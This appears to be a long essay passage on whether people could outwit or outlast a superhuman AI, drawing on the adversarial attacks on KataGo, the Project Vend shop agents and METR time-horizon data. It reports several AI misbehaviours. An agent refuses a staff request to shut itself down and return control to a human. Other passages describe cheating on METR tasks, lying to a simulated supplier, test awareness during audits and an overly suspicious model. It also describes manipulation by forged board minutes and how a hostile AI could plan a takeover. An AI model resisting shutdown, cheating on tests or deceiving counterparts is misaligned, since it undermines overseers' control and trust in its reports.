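A high average score is very weak evidence of how a system performs in the worst case. A program that always loses to one opponent in ten thousand and always beats the rest has an average score of 0.9999 and a worst-case score of zero.

An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has around 10^172 positions, and real training covers only a tiny fraction of them.

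Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and worked on both studies, told Scientific American (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that the team had started calling such programs "typically superhuman". Wu called them "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

A match in July 2026 gives an idea of how far apart average and worst-case performance can be. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin needed a two-stone handicap and extra time because people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued the two stones at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game heavily, then won the second by four and a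 half points after opening with a long standard sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up.

Shin then won the deciding game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already beaten an earlier version after giving it nine stones. Shin, the world's best player, received two stones and won without using a trick.

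The Chinese report also mentions that when a program leaves one of its groups undefended, human opponents assume it has already worked out a reply, so they avoid the fight. They are nearly always right to avoid it, but a player who thinks this way will never discover that KataGo has missed the danger. This habit may explain why the ring trick stayed hidden for so long.

### Losses in Dota 2 and chess

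People have also found weaknesses without a machine's help. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-on-five video game Dota 2, beat the world champions, OG, in two games in a row (OpenAI, 2019). A few days later OpenAI let anyone play against it online, partly to look for exploits, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*.

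Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that the bot won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42. Packt Hub noted that the human players had abandoned 3,140 of the games the bot won. Excluding those games, people won about 1% of the time. According to GamesBeat, the first human victory came after 459 games.

Four teams account for at least 19 of the 42 defeats. One won ten games, and the other three each won three in a row. If every team had a 1% chance in each game, three wins in a row would happen about once in a million tries. Skill explains some of this, since the first team to win was a professional one from Thailand, but OG was also professional and had lost both its games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes the run of ten wins to one consistent strategy, split-pushing, in which players spread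 out and attack several parts of the map instead of gathering for one big fight.

The best-known blind spot of chess programs is the *fortress*, a position in which the weaker side has closed off every way in, so the stronger side's extra pieces are useless. The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example that a beginner could recognise as a draw. The program Stockfish is rated about 3,700, more than 800 points above the human record, but it evaluated the position as a clear win until its search came close to the point where the game would end under the rule limiting play to fifty moves without progress.

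Fortresses occur in real games too. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game between programs in which Stockfish gave a drawn position a score of +7 after examining 11 billion positions. A score of +3 corresponds to a better than 99% chance of winning, and Stockfish's score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A neural network with no search put the chance of a draw at 76%. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish's evaluation indicated a certain win, but its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, gave up its queen to build a fortress and drew. Stockfish still won the match.

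Stockfish's developers knew about the problem. A commenter on the blog post explains that every change to the program has to pass a test in which versions of Stockfish play each other. Fortresses are so rare that detecting them did not add enough strength to justify the extra complexity. Testing changes this way improves average strength but can leave a known weakness in place for years. In January 2026 the Stockfish team announced that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions".

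People gain little from this weakness in practice. They would have to survive against Stockfish long enough to build a fortress, and even then they would only draw.

### What the winners had

The researchers who beat KataGo had a frozen copy of their opponent, as many attempts as their budget allowed, and nothing to lose when an attempt failed. They also used a computer to search for a way to win. People in a real conflict with an AI system might have some of these advantages, but probably not all of them.

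Developers normally have a copy of their own system, which is a real advantage because they can test it in as many simulated situations as their resources allow. The helper need not be very capable, since the adversary that beat KataGo was a bad Go player. But KataGo plays the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. A system that could recognise a test, and had a reason to hide its weaknesses, might behave differently in a real conflict. People facing a system that someone else had built in secret would have no copy to test. They might practise on a similar system, but the adversary's win rate dropped from 97% to about 5% when it played programs it had not trained against. Pelrine's success against Leela Zero is more encouraging because it suggests that a person who understands a trick can use it on another system, although those programs had all learned Go in much the same way.

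A system that keeps learning would be harder to exploit. KataGo was frozen while each new adversary trained against it, so the attackers always got to train last. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still looking for an exploit, so the attacker would have to find one and use it before the program adapted. In the nine-round arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

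Having only one attempt matters most before people have found a trick that works. Once the adversary had found the ring attack, a single game against KataGo would almost certainly have been enough. But the Dota 2 players had to find their strategy by playing the real opponent, and hundreds of teams lost before anyone won. If the first defeat had ended the contest, nobody would have discovered that split-pushing worked. A struggle over a power grid or a company's computers would be much harder to rehearse than a game, because nobody could reproduce every detail that might affect the outcome.

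### Does this refute step 2?

The Go results count against step 2 of the argument, the claim that people should not expect foreseeable blunders from a far more capable system. KataGo was far above human level and still made a mistake that a novice can learn to avoid. It still made versions of that mistake after its developers had spent more than a year trying to train it away. Tseng and colleagues also point out that Go ought to be an easy case, because each player has a limited set of legal moves, the programs train against an opponent from the start, and they play extremely well on average. If robustness is this hard in Go, it will probably be harder in the open-ended real world. Gleave expects the tricks people play on chatbots to be hard to eliminate too.

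Defenders of step 2 can reply that these are narrow programs that cannot reflect on their own mistakes. KataGo does not remember its previous games, and it cannot read a paper about the ring attack or work out why it keeps losing to a weak player. A person who had lost one game this way would be wary of rings from then on, even without knowing how to judge them. A more general system might do the same, or it might ask a differently trained program for a second opinion. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that a team of varied chess players based on AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles that people can solve but chess programs find hard than AlphaZero did alone.

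The reply is plausible, but understanding a mistake is not always enough to remove it. KataGo's developers understood the ring trick, yet the network kept losing to new variants of it. A system that reflected on its mistakes could, unlike KataGo, avoid positions it knows it misjudges. But that would protect it only from weaknesses it had already discovered, so an attacker who found a new one in private could still win the first game.

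Step 2 is therefore wrong if it means that a far more capable system will make no simple blunders. It is more plausible as a claim about what people can predict by thinking alone. Three years of public play did not reveal the ring trick, and the people who found it needed a copy of KataGo and a machine to search for its weaknesses.

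## Who outwits whom today, people or AI systems?

People needed a copy of KataGo and a machine to search for its weakness, but they can trick general-purpose AI models just by talking to them. The best-documented case comes from *Project Vend*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Project Vend* describes how an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers on the office messaging app. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, acted as wholesaler and restocked the fridge.

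### A shop that customers talked into losses

The customers were Anthropic staff, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It turned down orders for sensitive items and refused to explain how to make harmful substances. But it gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking them up. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

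The shop lost money partly through trickery and partly through Claudius's own poor decisions. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

A second report titled *Project Vend* (2025) came out in December. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and could always see what it had paid for an item. It also had a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic gave Seymour Cash little of the credit, since the agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting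 them helped more.

Staff could still fool Claudius. One claimed, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new chief executive, and Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job of chief executive. Another proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

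Anthropic also lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern's article, which To Vima republished, describes what nearly 70 journalists did to it in three weeks. One reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing the older version that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another cited a made-up company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them all away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt. The newer version, with Seymour Cash as chief executive, refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter presented forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers and all selling for profit. Seymour Cash accepted them, and everything was free again.

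More recent evidence suggests that such agents have become harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, who said in June 2026 that he doubted people could run the office shop much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, but about 25 Fortune journalists also tested a newer agent, Vendo, by giving it orders for a conference and trying to break it. One used Claude to forge a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff, and Vendo rejected it. Vendo had more trouble with ordinary work. Dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, so it recorded purchases it had not made and then ordered everything the night before the event.

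A larger successor to the office shop has been losing money without anyone tricking it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects press reports on Andon Market, where a Claude-based agent called Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September 2026. Visitors found few customers and little worth buying, and sales fell far short of the cost of running the AI. A shop's losses are therefore weak evidence that the AI running it is gullible, much weaker than the forged minutes.

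### Has resistance improved with capability or with training?

Project Vend cannot settle this, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the management at about the same time. The staff had also begun to tire of pestering Claudius for discounts. In the second phase, Claudius became much better at dealing with honest customers but improved rather less with dishonest ones. Anthropic had given it no specific training as a shopkeeper and no new defences against manipulation.

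The numbers are clearer for *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to make a model do something it was trained to refuse. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks for harmful hacking requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI partly credits new training techniques aimed at robustness. Astra is also more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that a developer who works on the problem can make quick progress.

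A persistent attacker could still get past a system that refuses 91.5% of attempts, so an average refusal rate is a poor measure of worst-case strength. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made twenty attempts would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915^20) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely, so the true figure could be much lower.

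These figures cover requests that a user makes openly. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document or web page that a model will read while working for somebody else. The forged minutes at the Wall Street Journal worked in a similar way, because Claudius took text in a file as an order from people with authority. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not help here, because the hidden instruction can be harmless in itself, such as a price change requested by the wrong person. To resist this kind of attack, a model has to work out who is entitled to give an order, and OpenAI's jailbreak figures do not measure that ability.

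### AI systems that outwit people

In conversation, people no longer have a general advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone is different from tricking them, and a donor may have heard good reasons to give. Still, social manipulation was one of the six abilities on Bostrom's list, and the AI systems were compared with experts in persuasion rather than members of the public.

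The most striking recent result involves Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months on it, with design help from the National Cyber Security Centre. They followed good security practice, left no deliberate way in, and expected the network to hold for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through on all 12 attempts. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

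The conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The test therefore does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. But the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used only about $50 of computing, so an attacker could afford to try many times. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

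Zero Energy bears directly on step 2. Its human designers tried to think of every route an intruder might take, and the models found one the designers had missed. The extra access makes it hard to say how large the oversight was, but the roles were the reverse of those in the Go experiments.

Progress had been quick. Earlier in 2026, the institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack against a weakly defended network, a task that takes human professionals about 20 hours. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next-best model completed 16 steps on average.

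AI shopkeepers have also started to cheat others. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each can of soda, told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and got the supplier to match that price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up deliberately. The suppliers were simulated, so the lie fooled no human trader. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without ever lying, averaging $15,515 against $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

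Models are also becoming better at noticing when people stage something for them, a problem that the researchers who tested KataGo did not face. A safety test is often a benign trick, in which testers invent a situation and hope the model will take it for real. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses what Anthropic found when it examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during staged audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape what it did, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so nobody outside the company can tell how far to discount the results.

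### Superhuman at one task and gullible at another

Training improves abilities unevenly, so AI systems can break into a hardened network and still accept forged minutes from a newspaper reporter. The two tasks have little in common. An attempted break-in gives quick feedback because it either works or fails, while a shopkeeper who believes a false story may never learn that it was false.

Even within a single field, people's idea of what is difficult can be a poor guide to what an AI system will find difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how often two models solved security challenges on real software and hardware:

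| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. Chance may explain some of this, but someone who assumed that a model that failed a medium problem would also fail a hard one would have been wrong in more than a third of cases. AI performance on everyday tasks is uneven too. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a dropped coaster and asks the shop assistant to pick it up.

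People can exploit a weakness in an AI system only until it is fixed, and results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show that this may not take long. The test consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap between those two scores means that part of the remaining weakness lay in the set-up around the model, which is much easier to change than the model itself.

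A plan made in March to defeat an AI system with puzzles of this kind would have been useless by November. The ring trick in Go worked for much longer. One difference is that ARC-AGI-3 measures average performance over a set of puzzles, while the Go attackers kept searching for a new worst case. A published benchmark also gives every laboratory a target, so opponents have a reason to keep a weakness secret, but a secret weakness is hard to test.

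### Lack of intelligence, or too much trust?

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's troubles came from its training to be helpful, which made it do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a more intelligent model with the same training might be just as easy to talk into a discount. But if Claudius instead couldn't tell an honest request from a dishonest one, greater intelligence should help.

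Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, offers a way to separate the two. Imagine that an agent gives each request a score for how genuine it looks, and accepts any request above some threshold. Intelligence affects how well the scores separate genuine requests from forgeries. Training to be trusting lowers the threshold. Suppose that both kinds of request have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and that the averages lie one standard deviation apart for a poor judge and three apart for a good one:

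| Agent | Genuine requests accepted | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judge, trusting | 95% | 74% |
| Poor judge, strict | 36% | 9% |
| Good judge, trusting | 95% | 9% |

The numbers are only an illustration, but an agent can resist forgeries without becoming more intelligent if it is willing to turn away most of its honest customers.

Claudius looks mostly like the trusting agent. It could refuse people, since it turned down harmful requests from the start. Its training had presumably made it strict about those requests and lenient about discounts. It could also follow the argument against discounts and then fail to act on it. Requiring it to check prices before quoting them helped a good deal, and this didn't take a more intelligent model. But ability mattered too. Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because the conversation had grown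 longer than it could handle well. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, also said that this version had fewer guardrails than the Claude models the public uses.

Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have made the opposite mistake, by being too suspicious. It is a strong model, scoring 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). But the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it came only 12th in the vending-machine simulation. It had recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. When a supplier went bust, it suspected a set-up, and it mistook customers' complaints for exam questions. Its suspicion was partly justified, because the simulation does include suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt. But it also bargained weakly and placed only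 small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Vendo showed better judgement when it rejected the forged letter but kept taking orders from the same people, though a single letter is limited evidence.

Both explanations are partly right, but only the part of the weakness that comes from poor judgement should shrink as the intelligence gap grows. The part that comes from training could in principle survive in a system far more capable than people, but relying on it to outwit such a system would be risky. Companies want agents that customers can't swindle, so developers have a commercial reason to train this kind of trust away. A system in open conflict with people could also become strict without becoming smarter, because it would no longer need to keep honest customers. During the Fortune test, Vendo also refused when a member of staff told it to shut itself down and hand control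 back to a human.

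## Do more capable systems fail at random or in a consistent direction?

People wouldn't need to outwit an advanced AI system if it were bound to fail on its own. The best-known argument that it would fail is a calculation associated with Yann LeCun. If a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task, then it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so about 90% of the time. Taking over a large organisation's computers might take thousands of steps, so by this calculation a system that looked reliable on short tasks would almost certainly fail at it.

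The calculation assumes that the system never repairs an error. Suppose instead that it catches and fixes nine errors in ten. If it goes wrong on 1% of steps, only 0.1% of steps now leave an error behind, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. But for a 1,000-step task, the chance is back down to 37%. To succeed as often on tasks ten times as long, a system has to leave a tenth as many errors per step. If its reliability didn't improve, it would almost always fail once tasks got long enough, so whether it can complete longer tasks depends largely on how fast its reliability improves.

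### How long a task can AI systems finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to this. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The 80% time horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

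The 50% horizon has grown quickly, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August. By March 2026 it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had so few long tasks. METR then added longer tasks and released its latest results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

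The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offers an explanation for the difference between the two horizons. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks of a given length would therefore succeed at 0.8^3 = 51% of tasks three times as long, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Applied to METR's figures, the model implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has about a 1.2% chance of failing per minute of human work and GPT-5 about 0.5%, so the rate more than halved within months.

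The measured 80% horizons are shorter than a third, at about a quarter of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than a fifth for GPT-5. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate, because a fuller analysis of METR's data had found that every model's failure rate falls as a task continues. In the new model, if T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

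(1/2)^((t/T)^k)

With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with a smaller k it falls over time. AI agents cluster around k = 0.6, while people come out at about 0.37. The change makes a large difference to how long a task an agent can complete very reliably:

| Success rate required | Horizon as a share of T, constant rate (k = 1) | Horizon as a share of T, falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
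| 80% | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 1/23 |
| 99% | 1/70 | 1/1,200 |

The estimated success rate on very long tasks, by contrast, is higher. An agent attempting a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon would succeed 0.1% of the time under the constant rate, but about 6% of the time with k = 0.6. A person with the same 50% horizon would succeed about 20% of the time. Ord warned that figures so far from the middle of the data are very uncertain. Another curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

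### Do agents slip, or do they meet tasks they cannot do?

METR's data also suggest that many of the failures are not random. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If success at this length were like tossing a coin, all six runs would have the same result on only a few per cent of the tasks, but they did on about two-thirds. Much of what looks like an accumulation of random slips therefore reflects which tasks GPT-5 could and could not do. Such a mixture would also make the failure rate appear to fall over time, because the agent fails early on the impossible tasks, and only the easier ones remain.

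*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a model that fits this picture better. It treats a task as an opponent with a rating and an attempt as a game against it. If the task's length t is used as the opponent's strength, an agent with a 50% horizon of T succeeds with probability T/(T + t), which is the Elo formula in another form. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of T, almost exactly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In this model, errors don't compound from step to step. A longer task is harder in the way that a stronger chess player is harder to beat, and a stronger agent could succeed more often without becoming more reliable at each step.

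The length of a task is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs steeply. Steady compounding would not produce that flat stretch. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

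The hope that long plans will collapse has better support from work that has no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Companies may give their AI some tasks that nobody could complete, which would exaggerate the difference, but a 33-fold difference could be greatly exaggerated and still be large. A plan to seize power would be more like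 this messy work than like a software exercise with automatic marking. However, these are weaknesses of today's systems, and the hope concerns systems far more capable than people.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Success rates do not show whether an agent that fails a task six times fails the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether a very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

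Their method comes from statistics. Give a model the same question many times and compare its answers with the correct one. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer, and *variance* measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The average squared error is then

error = bias² + variance

and *error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency between attempts and not from a consistent lean in one direction:

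error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction. Because this is a share, it can rise while the model improves. Suppose that the correct answer is 100 and that each of two models gives two answers equally often:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
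|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 106 and 114 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 14% |
| Large | 99 and 105 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 69% |

The large model's error is about a ninth of the smaller model's, and it is also more consistent, since its variance is lower. Its error-incoherence is still five times as high, because bias shrank by a larger proportion than variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. For two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (advanced science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities. They also used a set of questions about AI safety and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. They generally sampled at least 30 answers to each question or task.

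The clearest finding is that, on every kind of task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could have produced this pattern. To test this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

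Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, did better on MMLU questions of every difficulty, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

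In theory, averaging E answers from a model to the same question divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. With nine attempts, the large model in the table above would go from an error of 13 to 5, and its error-incoherence would drop from 69% to 20%. Hägele and colleagues observed the same fall in variance when they combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Letting models reason for longer also made most of them slightly more coherent, perhaps because it gave them more chances to backtrack.

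Some researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

### Does the result extend to systems far above human level?

The measurements support this conclusion for models like those tested, on tasks with a known right answer. It is harder to extend the conclusion to a system far more capable than people, and some of the reasons come from the paper itself.

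A question is only hard relative to a model. The hardest MMLU questions for Qwen3 are easy for later systems, and the study found that errors on easy questions become more consistent as models grow. If that pattern holds, a growing system would first become less coherent on a given task, then more coherent once the task became easy for it. Whether a far more capable system would be incoherent when trying to defeat people therefore depends on whether it would find that hard, which the study was supposed to help answer.

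The second difficulty is what the study counts as an error. Its tasks had clear goals, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not given the models a seriously wrong idea of those goals. They divide bias into the model's deviation from the objective it was trained on and that objective's deviation from what people actually wanted. More capability should shrink the first deviation along with the variance, but it does nothing to the second. They worry that the second would dominate the error where developers specify the objective badly. That would be the conflict of aims in step 3 of the argument, so the study's evidence is weakest for the case that matters most here.

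OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many of METR's test tasks that METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the figure was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. A model that cheats fails at the task the testers intended, but it fails in a consistent direction, towards a passing mark. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues more generally that some kinds of apparent incompetence are a reason to worry more about AI, because training rewards particular behaviour and the result may differ from what people wanted.

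Varied results can also come from a consistent goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night, and usually fails to open it, would look incoherent to anyone who recorded only the windows. The study measured outcomes, such as which software tests a repair passed, so it could not distinguish a model with no stable goal from one that pursued a stable goal unreliably. That difference matters greatly to anyone the goal would endanger.

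### Would a superintelligence still make mistakes?

The LessWrong post *superintelligent ai will make mistakes* argues that errors will persist above human level, because knowing facts is different from knowing how to do something. People acquire skills mostly by trying, failing and adjusting, and much of what is in books began as a record of someone's attempts. A superintelligence could learn from all the recorded attempts and so need fewer of its own. But if it tried something radically new, it would have no record to learn from and would have to make some of the mistakes itself. However capable it became, there would always be things it was still learning to do.

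One commenter replied that an extremely intelligent system would make almost no mistakes. It could simulate atoms, use that to work out a simulation of molecules that needs less computing power, and continue up through cells and people to the whole world. A simulation of a million identical parts needs only one set of parameters, so the system could fit it with relatively little data and make its mistakes there instead of in reality. The commenter's one exception was that a system cannot simulate something smarter than itself without in effect building it. This reply is plausible for engineering, where people already test designs on computers, but much less convincing for a struggle against people, whose decisions may depend on details the system has never observed. Small errors in a simulation can also grow at each level until its predictions are useless.

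The post is therefore probably right that errors would persist, but its author does not find this reassuring. The author expects a superintelligence to be able to kill people if it wants to, and fears that it might also do so accidentally by mishandling some advanced physics. The system would make errors on tasks at the limit of its abilities, and defeating humanity would not be at that limit for long. Another commenter noted that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem contained a mistake, and that mistakes at this level would not help chimpanzees in a conflict with people.

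A less capable system could be dangerous too, because its mistakes only save people if they make fewer mistakes themselves. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that moderately superhuman systems might defeat humanity without a brilliant plan, because people would respond incompetently.

### Random failures are not reliable failures

An advanced system will very likely fail by itself sometimes, but random failures give people no reason to count on one happening when they need it.

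Suppose a hostile system has a plan with 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. The plan has a 63% chance of failing, but the system's opponents can't tell which step will go wrong or what will happen when it does, so they can't neglect any defense on the assumption that the plan will fail before reaching it. If a failed attempt does not set the system back and the attempts are independent, five attempts give it about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Opponents could prevent this if they noticed the first failure and reacted.

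Random errors are also the easiest kind for a system to reduce without knowing what causes them. It can draw up the same plan several times and keep what the versions agree on, which removes much of the random variation. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical once a system is acting in the world, because it cannot take back an action and try again. But a system can compare plans before it acts and rehearse the steps it could not undo.

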